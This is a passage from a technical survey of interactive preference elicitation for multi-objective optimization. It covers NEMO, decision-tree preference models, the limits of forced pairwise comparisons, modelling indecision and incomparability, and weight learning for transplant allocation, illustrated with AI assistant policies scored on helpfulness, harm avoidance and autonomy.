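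Suppose the decision maker has said only that she prefers P5 to P2. If the curves must be straight lines, which amounts to linear weights, her answer again means that 16a > 5h + 10s. Doubling this gives 32a > 10h + 20s, which implies 35a > 5h + 20s, the condition for P4 to beat P3. So P4 is necessarily better than P3, although she has never seen either. If the curves can bend, this no longer follows. The harm avoidance curve might rise steeply between 70 and 85, where her answer gives no information about it, and that would put P3 ahead.

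NEMO sorts solutions into fronts by necessary preference instead of dominance. After this one answer, the first front contains P1, P4 and P5 if the curves are straight, and everything except P2 and P7 if they can bend. NEMO also changes crowding distance. It picks a representative function, one that separates the necessarily ranked pairs by the widest margin, and measures distances in the values this function assigns, so a criterion no longer counts for more just because its scale has bigger numbers.

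Branke and colleagues tested NEMO on two standard problems with two criteria each, using a population of 32 solutions and one comparison every 1, 10 or 20 generations. In the first problem, the simulated decision maker weighted the criteria linearly. NEMO needed about 40 generations to find a solution as good as the one NSGA-II found after 95. Modelling preferences with straight lines worked better here than with free curves, even when the version with free curves received ten times as many comparisons. With only one comparison every 20 generations, the free curves hardly focused the search.

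In the second problem, the simulated decision maker judged solutions by their worst weighted score, and her favourite lay on a part of the front that no linear weights can reach. The search using straight lines improved quickly at first, then got worse and settled at one end of the front. It found the right region when it used free curves. These averages come from only four runs of NEMO per setting, but more runs wouldn't remove the failure because its cause is mathematical.

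### How a method can avoid its own contradictions

NEMO picks its questions at random from pairs in which neither solution is necessarily preferred. Branke and colleagues point out that this stops people from giving inconsistent answers. It can also leave errors in NEMO's model undetected.

Suppose the program assumes linear weights for the decision maker who prefers P6 to both P2 and P5. It first asks her to compare P6 with P2, and she picks P6, which means that 6a > 7h + 4s. It follows that 2h + 10a > 6s, which is the condition for P5 to beat P6. The program therefore concludes that P5 is necessarily better than P6 and never asks her to compare them. Without that second answer, the impossible inequality never appears. The program steers away from her favourite policy, and her recorded answers contain no inconsistency.

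An easy remedy is for the program to occasionally ask the decision maker a question whose answer the model already predicts. If her answers differ from the predictions more often than carelessness would explain, the model needs a different form.

A 2016 version of the method, NEMO-II-Ch, changes form in this way. It starts with linear weights, which need few answers, and moves to a more flexible formula, the Choquet integral, once no linear weights fit the answers. This formula gives weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. With three criteria, a policy's overall score is its lowest score, plus the difference between its lowest and middle scores multiplied by the weight of the two criteria on which it does better, plus the difference between its middle and highest scores multiplied by the weight of its best criterion alone.

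If every pair of criteria has a weight of 0.4 and every single criterion a weight of 0.1, P6 gets 66 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 66.2, while P5 gets 64.6 and P2 gets 64.5. If all these weights were zero, only the lowest score would count, as it does for someone who judges an assistant entirely by its weakest side. No additive function can represent that rule exactly. If the weight of each pair equals the sum of its two single weights, and the three single weights add up to 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. With three criteria, the more flexible formula has six weights to learn instead of three. The change of form still depends on one of the program's questions exposing the contradiction.

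### A preference model in the form of a tree

Quadt and colleagues wanted a model that a decision maker could read, so their method, DT-PBO-NSGA, learns a decision tree. The tree splits according to whether a score is above some threshold. Its branches end in leaves, each of which covers one region of possible scores and has an estimated value.

To choose a threshold, the program scores how well each candidate separates the winners of past comparisons from the losers. It counts the pairs with the winner above the threshold and the loser below, subtracts the number with the winner below and the loser above, and divides the absolute difference by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means that the threshold separates every winner from its loser in the same direction.

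P6 won both comparisons, against P2 and P5. A threshold of 63 on harm avoidance separates P6 only from P5, and a threshold of 63 on autonomy separates it only from P2, so each gets 0.5. A threshold of 69 on helpfulness gets 1, because P6 scores 68 and both P2 and P5 score more. The program therefore splits on helpfulness and puts the less helpful policies in the better leaf. It then discards the pairs that the split has separated. No pairs remain, so the tree is finished.

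The decision maker wants a balanced assistant, not an unhelpful one, but in these two comparisons the more helpful policy happened to be weak on another objective. Quadt and colleagues saw something similar when they applied the method to designing cars for crash safety. After 12 answers from a simulated decision maker who wanted light cars, the best leaf contained only cars that weighed *at least* 1,676 kilograms. They explain that heavier designs allowed better results on the two safety criteria. So the tree describes where a decision maker's favourites lie on the front, which is different from what she values.

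The survival rule limits the damage because it sorts by dominance first, then by leaf, and uses crowding distance or a similar measure of spread only to break remaining ties. P7 is in the better leaf because its helpfulness is 65, but it still ranks behind P5, which is Pareto optimal. However, P3 and P4 now rank ahead of P2 and P5 only because of their low helpfulness.

More answers help but may not settle which tree is right. If she also prefers P6 to P3 and P4, two trees fit her answers equally well. The best leaf requires an autonomy of at least 63 and a harm avoidance of at least 65.5 in the first tree, and a helpfulness between 64 and 69 in the second. A new policy that scores (80, 66, 65) would be in the best leaf of the first tree but not of the second. If she can see the trees, she can reject the second one immediately rather than through further comparisons.

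The program calculates the leaves' values with a formula much like Bradley-Terry, but with normally distributed errors. It initially assumes that every value is near zero, and her answers push the values apart. With Quadt and colleagues' settings, a leaf that wins two out of two comparisons has an estimated 91 percent chance of winning the next one. The program also calculates a margin of error for each value, which it needs to choose its next question.

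### Choosing the next question

A decision maker might answer ten or twenty questions before she loses patience, so it matters which ones the program asks. DT-PBO-NSGA chooses the pair whose better member has the highest expected value. Suppose one leaf has a value of 1, known almost exactly. A second leaf has an expected value of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a third has an expected value of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The better of the first and second leaves has an expected value of about 1.0, since the second is rarely better than the first. The better of the first and third has an expected value of about 1.4. The program therefore asks her to compare the first and third leaves, because the third might turn out to be much better despite its lower expected value.

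This rule would never compare two solutions from the same leaf, because the tree gives them the same value. Quadt and colleagues therefore add a bonus for pairs within the best leaf whose comparison is likely to change the scores of possible splits. A larger bonus makes the program refine the region it already rates highest, while a smaller one makes it explore other regions. They found that a smaller bonus works better when the answers contain more errors. The program also keeps an archive of solutions from the whole front, so it can still ask about regions the population has left and return to them if the decision maker changes her mind.

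Few other methods choose questions so carefully. Of the 21 methods in the table that Quadt and colleagues compiled, 8 pick questions at random, 4 always ask about the solutions that currently look best, and 3 aim for a varied set. Quadt and colleagues list only 3 in the table as using active learning, which means choosing questions based on what the program could learn from the answers, and they count only 2 of those in the text. Random questions are wasteful late in a session, when the model can already predict most of the answers. Asking only about the solutions that currently look best can miss a better region.

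Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, studied the related problem of when to stop asking questions. In their method, the options are a fixed list, and the user says how many times better one option is than another. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 questions. Their program ranks the options again after each answer, then asks the user to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet been compared with. It stops once the estimated chance that the leader is more than 5 percent worse than the best option falls to 10 percent.

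In simulations with a limit of two extra questions per option, this rule cut those questions by 11 to 36 percent. The loss exceeded 5 percent in at most 9.5 percent of the runs that the rule stopped, so the estimate was about right. The estimate depends on assumptions about the size of people's errors, which may not hold for real users. Still, a stated chance of error is more useful to a decision maker than PI-EMO-VF's check, which doesn't measure how uncertain the fitted function is.

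### Better averages or a better best solution

Quadt and colleagues tested DT-PBO-NSGA on 21 standard problems with two to five criteria and five types of simulated decision maker. Some of the decision makers accepted trade-offs readily, while others strongly disliked any score below a reference level. In each of four rounds, the program asked one question per criterion, for a total of 8 questions with two criteria and 20 with five.

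They compared it with two other interactive methods. DT-EMOA also uses a tree, but learns from the differences between two solutions' scores. PBO-R-NSGA-III uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit almost any smooth function but that a person can't read. The table shows how far each method's final solutions were from the simulated decision maker's ideal, compared with the same kind of search without questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

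| Method | Average solution, 4 criteria | Best solution, 4 criteria | Average solution, 5 criteria | Best solution, 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-PBO-NSGA | −41% | +7% | −34% | +22% |
| PBO-R-NSGA-III | −48% | +76% | −53% | +109% |
| DT-EMOA | −43% | +131% | −43% | +184% |

All three methods improved the average solution, but the *best* solution in the final population was worse than without questions. The search without questions covers the whole front, so it nearly always has something close to anyone's favourite. The interactive methods concentrate on one region and miss the favourite if that region is slightly wrong. DT-PBO-NSGA has this problem least because it keeps the largest region.

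Despite these results, the questions can still be useful. With five criteria, the population contains 128 solutions, and the search without questions leaves the decision maker to find her favourite among them. Her answers mainly reduced the number of solutions she had to look at, rather than making the search faster as in the NEMO experiments, because the program had already run for hundreds of generations and found most of the front before it asked anything. NEMO's faster search matters more when scoring a solution takes a lot of computation, as it does when each one is a newly trained model.

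The comparison with DT-EMOA is a little unfair because that method runs on NSGA-II, which has trouble with four or more criteria even before any questions. PBO-R-NSGA-III doesn't have this problem, so the tree's advantage over it in finding the best solution is more convincing. The tree did poorly on two problems in which the front is close to a single curve, because thresholds on separate criteria divide the space into boxes, which fit a curve badly. Quadt and colleagues had no human participants, so they haven't yet shown that people understand the trees or make better decisions with them.

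### Flexible models and readable ones

Machine learning has given these methods much more flexible preference models. In *Brain-Computer Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (BC-EMO)* (2009), Battiti and Passerini fitted the decision maker's preferences with a support vector machine, a technique used mainly for classification elsewhere. Li, Lai and Yao (2022), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*, used a small neural network trained with the same kind of loss as a reward model. The network can guide three families of evolutionary algorithm, and they tested it on 48 problems with up to ten criteria. It needs many answers, though. Every ten generations, the program compares ten solutions in pairs, which makes 45 comparisons.

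Li and colleagues illustrate the training with four solutions, three comparisons, and a network so simple that it amounts to linear weights. All three criteria are to be minimized. After training, the network ranks the four solutions correctly, but its weights favor higher values on two of the criteria. As with the tree that favored less helpfulness, the comparisons were between solutions on the front, where a lower value on one criterion went with higher values on the others. The mistake is visible here from the signs of the three weights, but it would be much harder to find in a network with a hidden layer.

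Flexible models usually need more answers and are harder to check, but simple ones may be unable to express what the decision maker wants. Linear weights need the fewest answers but are wrong about P6. Additive curves are still fairly easy to read, since she can see on each one where extra points stop mattering to her. But even simple models can mislead. Quadt and colleagues note that weights are hard to interpret, and they rate only 4 of the 21 methods in their table as highly interpretable. A small tree is easy to read, but one with thirty leaves would be little easier to read than a neural network.

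In any of these models, the value should never fall when a score improves and the others stay the same. NEMO guarantees this but DT-PBO-NSGA doesn't, and Quadt and colleagues list it as a future improvement that should also reduce the number of answers needed. The evolutionary methods can partly do without the guarantee because they sort by dominance separately. A company that trained an assistant directly on the fitted model would have no such protection, and a model that had learned a preference for "helpfulness below 69" would reward the assistant for being less helpful.

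### Why the questions became simpler

The questions became simpler as the models became more complex. In the table of Quadt and colleagues, pairwise comparisons mainly replaced another easy question, which asks the decision maker to pick the best or worst of a whole set. Before 2019, 4 of 10 methods asked this, and since then only 1 of 11 has.

Li and colleagues give a broader list of 21 entries, only 6 of which use pairwise comparisons. Of the others, two use trade-off rates, and in several the user judges the importance of criteria or sorts them into classes, as in NIMBUS. NIMBUS, NAUTILUS and one of the trade-off methods use mathematical programming instead of an evolutionary algorithm.

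Li and colleagues defend the shift by arguing that asking directly for weights or target levels is demanding and invites errors, especially when there are many criteria and the decision maker doesn't know what is possible. This is a good argument against asking for weights at the start, but a weaker one against asking for a target halfway through, when she has already seen what the front looks like. At least one paper, *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018), tries to get more information from each answer. It asks for a score for each solution, which shows how much better one is than another as well as which is better. The program estimates the scores of new solutions from those of similar ones and moves its search directions towards the most promising.

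If the decision maker who likes P6 said "I don't want any score below 65", only P6 would remain, and she could skip most of the comparisons in this section. None of PI-EMO-VF, NEMO and DT-PBO-NSGA can accept that remark. They have to infer it from her choices, and the tree came close only after four choices.

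## What forced comparisons miss: priorities about whole rules, and indecision

A decision maker who compares P2 with P5 judges two complete policies, but a labeler who compares two replies to one prompt sees a single case and usually has to pick a reply even if she can't decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe mathematically what the labeler's choice fails to capture. People care about how a system treats different cases relative to each other, and a judgment about one case can't express that. In some cases, a person's values also conflict so evenly that any choice she makes is partly arbitrary.

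### Priorities that no single case reveals

In Flanigan and Si's model, a decision rule assigns an output to every possible input, much as an assistant's policy determines its reply to every prompt. A person judges rules by several priorities. Each priority is a complete ranking of the rules, with a utility for each rule. Each priority also has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Flanigan and Si call this internal pluralism. Each priority has its own authority, and the person may have no settled overall ranking.

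To answer a question about one case, she has to consider what the rule does in all the others. A priority is *perfectly separable* if the other cases make no difference to how strongly it favours one output over another. Average harm avoidance is perfectly separable, because a safer reply raises the average by the same amount whatever the other replies are. A priority is *inseparable* if it can favour either output, depending on what the rule does in the other cases.

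Suppose an assistant receives the same question about a painkiller dose in English and in Portuguese. It can give each user a full answer or refer them to a pharmacist. The decision maker mainly wants both users to get the same kind of response (weight 0.9). She also slightly prefers full answers in English and referrals in Portuguese, because her staff can check only the English text (weight 0.1).

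| English / Portuguese | Equal treatment | Checkable answers | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full / full | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Referral / referral | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Full / referral | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Referral / full | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now she sees only the English question. Equal treatment favours the full answer if the Portuguese speaker also gets one, and the referral if he doesn't. These two possibilities cancel out, so she follows her minor preference for checkable answers and picks the full answer in English. For the same reason, she picks the referral in Portuguese. A program that combines her answers produces a rule worth 0.10 to her, although a rule worth 0.95 was available. Flanigan and Si get the same result for someone who wants to share two goods equally but slightly favours a relative.

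They call a priority *perfectly inseparable* when it favours each output equally strongly across all the ways the rest of the rule could turn out. They prove that removing such a priority changes only how random the answers are overall. Its weight could therefore be anything from 0 to just under 1, and no number of single-case comparisons can narrow that range. Nothing in the answers reveals the problem either, because a Bradley-Terry model can fit those in the example exactly. A thousand matched pairs of questions would give the same result as one pair, since each choice would still depend on what the matching user gets.

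Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but a standard program interprets those answers incorrectly. Suppose someone wants group A to receive 55 percent of donated organs and group B 45 percent, and there are two organs. Flanigan and Si score a rule by subtracting the squared deviations from these shares. Giving one organ to A improves the score by 0.6 if B gets the other, while giving it to B improves the score by 0.4 if A gets the other. On average, she therefore leans towards A for each organ, so the program assigns both to A. That scores −0.405, whereas an even split scores −0.005. In some cases no separable model fits the answers at all, and an analyst may mistake a consistent view about fairness for carelessness.

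The proof assumes that the person gives equal weight to everything the rule might do elsewhere. A real labeler would probably imagine one specific case, such as other users getting full answers because the assistant usually gives them. Her choice would then reflect both her concern for equal treatment and a guess that the program doesn't account for. The analyst can avoid this by telling her what the other user gets, or by asking her to compare whole rules, such as full/full with full/referral. This is another reason to have people judge results as well as single decisions. The company would also need a new column in its table, such as the percentage of matched questions that each policy treats alike.

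Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in words how the rule should behave, turning each description into a formula, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They haven't tested this on people. "Equal treatment" could be expressed by several reasonable formulas, and single-case comparisons still couldn't reveal the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority.

### Indifferent or torn

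Forcing a choice can also lose information when every priority is separable. To compare two policies, Flanigan and Si's program adds up the weighted advantages of each one separately. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake, and the difference between them measures how clear the choice is.

- If the sum is below a threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the sum is high enough but the difference is less than a set fraction of it, she is conflicted.
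- Otherwise she prefers the policy with more evidence.

The table applies this to the seven policies, with equal weights, each criterion divided by its range, and both thresholds at 0.25.

| Pair | Evidence for first | Evidence for second | Sum | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, P7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | prefers P2 |
| P2, P6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 | indifferent |
| P2, P5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.03 | conflicted |
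| P1, P4 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.14 | conflicted |

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so it treats choosing between P2 and P6 as about as hard as choosing between P2 and P5, even though she hardly cares about the first choice and is torn over the second. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are exactly the special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero.

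A person who is torn has incomplete preferences, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish this from indifference. If she finds P2 and P5 exactly equal, raising P2's helpfulness from 75 to 76 should make her choose P2, but if she is torn, one extra point probably won't settle her choice.

### What undecided people do

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. Each person answered 15 questions, and the first group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30 percent.

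Neither of the two easy ways to handle the coin answers reproduces the forced group's result. In that group, 83 percent of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. Dropping the coin answers from the other group gives 89 percent, and counting each one as half a vote for both patients gives 77 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. People who can't decide apparently still lean one way, so forcing them to choose yields some information, but a program can't distinguish these weak leanings from firm judgments.

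"Flip a coin" is also an ambiguous answer. Some people may have chosen it because they thought a lottery was the fairest rule, rather than because they couldn't decide. McElfresh and colleagues list other possible reasons, including that both options are bad, that both are good, or that each is better in some respect.

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in 20 existing interviews about kidney allocation, each covering three comparisons. They counted hedging, changing one's mind, saying the choice was difficult, weighing both sides at length and being uncomfortable at having to choose. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 interviews had signs in at least two of the three comparisons. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Hedging is a weak sign, though, since many people say "I think maybe" about things they are fairly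 sure of.

An undecided person who has to choose may also choose differently next time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that her choices will then look irrational under the assumption that she can rank all the options. A program that makes this assumption would treat her reversals as errors, although she made no mistake.

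### Learning with and without "cannot decide"

Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure how much value is lost by forcing a choice. Each case had five candidates, each scored on five features, and the program had to learn how much weight a simulated person gave each feature. They repeated this for 40 random sets of weights. The program assumed Bradley-Terry answers throughout, but the person used a different rule whenever she was conflicted or indifferent. The table gives the losses as percentages of the available range of value.

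| How she chooses when undecided | Average loss | Loss on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small enough that a company might reasonably accept them. The errors in the weights were larger, between 14 and 24 percent of the maximum possible error. These errors matter if anyone reads the weights as a statement of what she values. For example, when she followed her most important priority, the program overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of the 40 runs.

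In a second set of simulations, she could report being undecided. Flanigan and Si compared a program that used these reports with one that discarded them and one that received forced answers perfectly following the Bradley-Terry formula. In these results, both thresholds are 0.4, and the largest possible weight error is 2.

| Program | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
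|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Receives perfect forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The comparison of P2 and P5 shows why indecision is informative. If the decision maker is conflicted and the threshold is 0.25, the weighted evidence from P5's extra autonomy must be between 0.6 and 1.67 times the combined evidence from P2's extra helpfulness and harm avoidance. A clear preference for P5 would show only that the ratio is at least 1.67, with no upper limit.

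It made almost no difference whether she could distinguish conflict from indifference or had to give the same answer for both. The program also learned nearly as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds. Forcing her to choose worked better only in the most extreme setting, where she was undecided about almost everything.

The simulations probably exaggerate the gain, because the simulated person makes random errors when choosing between candidates but never when judging whether enough is at stake for her to care. Many of her answers therefore contain perfectly reliable information, which real answers wouldn't. The program also chose its own questions, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the benefit might be smaller with random ones. The simulations are a good reason to try a "cannot decide" button, but they don't show that it would make learning forty times more accurate with people.

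### A model with four answers

Flanigan and Si's simulated program knows the features and learns their weights. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study the harder task of learning the criteria themselves. A person compares two complete runs of a system's behaviour and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal or they are incomparable. Programs that learn from comparisons have usually discarded "incomparable" answers. Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that the criteria conflict, and call their approach comparison-based reinforcement learning.

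Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score. Write δ₁, δ₂ and so on for the first option's advantage on each criterion, which is negative where it is worse. Write D for how much these advantages differ from each other, calculated by subtracting their average from each, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. The scores are

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)/2
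- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × D + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α represents the person's general tendency to say "equal", β her general tendency to say "incomparable", and γ her sensitivity to conflict. With one criterion and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

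Measured in tens of points, P2's advantages over P5 are 0.5, 1.0 and −1.6, and D is 1.95. With α and γ at 0.5 and β at 0, "incomparable" has a probability of 42 percent, against 15 percent for "P2 is better" and 17 percent for "P5 is better". P2's advantages over P7 are 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so D is 0.41, and "P2 is better" has a probability of 65 percent. For two identical policies, the most likely answer is "equal", at 35 percent.

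D measures how unequal the advantages are, even if they all point the same way. A policy that is far better on one criterion and no worse on the others has a high D, although nobody has a reason to call it incomparable. A low γ prevents this mistake, but γ must also be high enough to detect real conflicts. Drago and colleagues show that no value of γ does both with four or more criteria.

### Why training can get stuck

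Training is most reliable when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), because every downhill path then leads to the lowest point. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between the scores. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model of the four answers can have this property and also meet some basic requirements. "Equal" must be the most likely answer when two options are the same on every criterion, and "incomparable" must be the most likely when each option is far better than the other on some criterion.

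If the first option is x points more helpful than the second and x points less safe, "incomparable" must be the most likely answer when x is very negative or very positive. Its loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, therefore levels off at a finite value in both directions, and a convex curve can do that only if it is flat. So "incomparable" has the same probability for every x. Similar reasoning shows that the other three probabilities must also be constant. This is a contradiction, because "equal" has to be the most likely answer when x is near zero but not at the extremes.

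When someone answers "incomparable", the first option might be more helpful and less safe, or safer and less helpful. Training may settle on the explanation that fits the other answers badly. Drago and colleagues' error bound includes a term for this, which grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They give a procedure for finding the best fit with two criteria, but have no efficient one for three.

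### What the four answers can recover

Even with perfect training, the program can't fully recover the criteria. The formula depends only on the sum of the advantages and on D, so different sets of criteria can produce the same answers. The program can always learn the sum. With two criteria, it can also learn each one, but not which is which or how large the disagreement between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of criteria fit equally well. For example, advantages of about 1.35, −1.41 and −0.03 have the same sum and the same D as those of P2 over P5, so they give the same probabilities. The program could detect that some criteria conflict, but not that autonomy conflicts with harm avoidance.

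These results assume that the analyst knows the number of criteria and that each one is a weighted sum of known features. With two criteria, any policy that is best under some weighting of the learned criteria is also best under some weighting of the true ones. With three, the policy is at least close to Pareto optimal, and with more than three, the general guarantee is vacuous. This last step uses weighted sums, so it would again miss P6. Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory on a small simulated grid, without human participants.

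Most of this uncertainty disappears for a company that has already named and scored its criteria. In practice, this means asking a person who answers "incomparable" which criterion favours each side, since even a one-sentence reply would provide information that no number of four-way labels can.

### Outranking methods

Multicriteria analysts have worked with incomparability for decades, though it may be new in reward models. Bernard Roy and others developed outranking methods, in which one option outranks another if there are good enough reasons to call it at least as good. Two options are incomparable if neither outranks the other.

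Suppose an analyst decides that one option outranks another only if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and is no more than 15 points worse on the third. P2 does better than P5 on helpfulness and harm avoidance but scores 16 points lower on autonomy, so it doesn't outrank P5. P5 does better only on autonomy, so it doesn't outrank P2 either. The method leaves the pair unranked, and the analyst reports this to the decision maker.

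Here the analyst calculates incomparability from stated limits, whereas the two 2026 models infer a person's priorities from her answers. The older approach is easier to inspect, since she can object to the 15-point limit, but the result can change abruptly at the limit. If the limit were 16 points, P2 would outrank P5. Incomparability differs from a lack of necessary preference in NEMO, because that lack may only mean that the person hasn't answered enough questions yet.

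Drago and colleagues take from this literature a distinction between incomparability due to missing information and incomparability due to conflict. If a person can't choose between two medical replies because she doesn't know the correct dose, she needs to look it up. If she knows the facts and is still torn, the program should record the conflict.

### Avoiding effort, and having to act

Flanigan and Si concede that people might press "cannot decide" to avoid thinking. That would be a problem, because the program would treat a lazy answer as evidence that the two sides are nearly balanced. Experiments that Drago and colleagues review suggest that laziness isn't the only reason people postpone choices. They do so more often when the options conflict, and also when the options are similarly attractive. In one study, people who were allowed to postpone chose more consistently than people who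 had to choose, but anyone who skips the hard questions will look more consistent on the rest.

An analyst can check for avoidance by including some easy pairs. P2 beats P7 on every criterion, so a person who often can't decide between policies like these is either not trying or responding to a criterion the analyst left out. If she is undecided more often as the session goes on, whichever pair she sees, she is probably tired. Asking anyone who answers "cannot decide" to say what favours each policy also removes the incentive to avoid choosing, because that answer then takes at least as much work as a choice.

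Choosing an option doesn't require believing that it is better. This answers another objection, that a preference which doesn't settle the matter is useless because the assistant has to reply somehow. Drago and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's view that, when preferences are incomplete, it is rational to choose any option that no other option beats. For example, the company can adopt P5 because it is easier to maintain, without recording that the decision maker preferred it to P2. If she later finds a reason to favour P2, there will be no false label to correct.

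This freedom needs a limit when a program makes several choices in a row. Suppose a decision maker prefers one policy to another only when it is at least as good on every criterion. P5 and P1 are incomparable for her, and so are P1 and P7. A program that may switch freely between incomparable policies could go from P5 to P1 and then to P7, which is worse than P5 on all three criteria. It should either choose from the whole list each time or keep a record of the policies it has given up and never switch to a policy she likes less than one on the record.

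## Turning answers into a decision policy

If a company has a list of seven policies, the decision maker only has to pick one. Many systems have no such list. A transplant system, for example, has to choose a patient whenever a donor heart arrives, so somebody has to turn people's answers into a rule for choosing. The developer can ask all the questions before optimization starts or keep asking them during training.

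### A transplant system as the test case

The US currently assigns adult donor hearts using a rule, written by experts, with 68 priority tiers based on urgency, blood type and distance. Officials are considering a points formula like the one already used for lungs. To set the weights in such formulas, they ask people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, matters more, all else being equal. The question doesn't include the range of values each attribute can take, and respondents don't say what the system should achieve.

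Zilberstein and colleagues asked about results instead, because a program can then search for the rule that achieves them. In one comparison, option A gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart and option B gained 10.4. One-year survival without a transplant was 53.5 percent under A and 67.4 percent under B, but A gave transplants to more patients from disadvantaged communities. The screen also showed the rates as numbers of people, such as 692 fewer deaths a year under B. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

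The program invents these outcomes, and no real policy needs to produce them. It can therefore ask whatever is most informative.

### How each answer cuts away weights

The program assumes linear weights that add up to 1. At the start, any such weights are possible, and each answer rules out those that contradict it. The Zionts-Wallenius method also works this way, but its questions can only be about existing policies. This program instead constructs each question so that either answer rules out a large part of the remaining weights.

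The method finds the analytic center of the remaining weights, which is roughly a point well away from all the boundaries. It then constructs two outcomes that are equally good under the central weights and differ in the direction where the remaining weights are most spread out.

In the AI assistant example, the center is initially one third for each criterion. The program might ask whether 10 more points of helpfulness are worth losing 10 points of autonomy. A decision maker whose rates are 1, 0.5 and 0.8 says yes, so helpfulness must have more weight than autonomy, which rules out half of the possible weights. The new center is about 0.59 for helpfulness, 0.25 for harm avoidance and 0.16 for autonomy. Helpfulness and harm avoidance are now the most uncertain pair, so the program asks whether 12 more points of harm avoidance are worth losing 5 points of helpfulness. She says yes again, which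 leaves 29 percent of the original possible weights.

People make mistakes when two options are close, so the program keeps weights that contradict an answer only slightly. It stops when the remaining weights are all close together. This usually happens quickly, but the answers can stop narrowing the weights before then, and nobody can say in advance how many questions the method will need.

### Sieving, and what it guarantees

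If the weights are still too uncertain after 30 questions, the program switches to a method called sieving, which uses a list of millions of possible outcomes. The outcomes are scaled so that the squares of each one's scores add up to 1. With this scaling, a person's favorite outcome has scores in the same proportions as her weights, so finding it reveals her weights. For example, if her weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, her favorite is about (0.73, 0.36, 0.58).

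1. The program draws a random sample from the list and adds the best outcome found so far.
2. The person sorts the sample by answering pairwise comparisons.
3. The program deletes every outcome that her ranking shows to be no better than the top one.
4. It repeats this until few outcomes remain, and she compares those directly.

The third step can delete outcomes she has never seen. If she dislikes a change, linear weights imply that she would also dislike twice that change, or that change combined with another she dislikes. On average, each round deletes at least half the list, which limits the expected number of questions. Her answers from the cutting phase help delete more outcomes.

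With d criteria and a permitted error of ε, the expected number of questions grows no faster than d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)). No method can do better than d log(1/ε), because each question has only three possible answers and the answers must distinguish all the different sets of weights. In simulations with six criteria, sieving alone needed over 100 questions at high precision and cutting alone up to about 50, while combining them took fewer than either.

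The guarantee depends on the answers being consistent. When they aren't, a chain of deductions can magnify small errors, so the program used with real people limits the length of these chains. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the number of questions may not hold for this version.

### Why they chose linear weights

Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that learning arbitrary preferences can take exponentially many questions, even if a higher score on a criterion never makes an outcome worse. Suppose a person has a list of acceptable groups of criteria, each containing half of all the criteria, and is satisfied only when an outcome scores well enough on every criterion in one of those groups. Her list may include any of the possible groups. There are 20 possible groups with 6 criteria and 184,756 with 20 criteria. The outcomes are scaled so that none can satisfy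 more than one group, so the number of questions needed grows with the number of possible groups.

To satisfy two such people, a program has to find a group on both lists. In the worst case, this requires an amount of information proportional to the number of possible groups, whatever questions the program asks.

This is a good reason to assume that preferences have some structure, but not that the structure must be linear. Additive curves and the Choquet integral also rule out most of these strange preferences. The heart study has only six criteria, too few for exponential growth to be a serious problem. Whether linear weights are good enough therefore depends on how well they predict people's answers.

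### What the participants answered

Twenty-six members of academic communities finished, needing 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Another 22 gave up after 8.3 questions on average. More than half of those who finished had doctorates, so they may not represent patients or the public.

Each person then answered 10 random questions that the program hadn't used. The learned weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80.0 percent when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call". When they also counted wrong predictions as correct if the two options differed in value by no more than 0.1, the figure was 93.6 percent. That suggests most of the errors were on close choices, though a tolerance always makes a model look better. Comparing these results with predictions from equal weights, or from the group's average weights, would show how much each person's own answers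 contributed.

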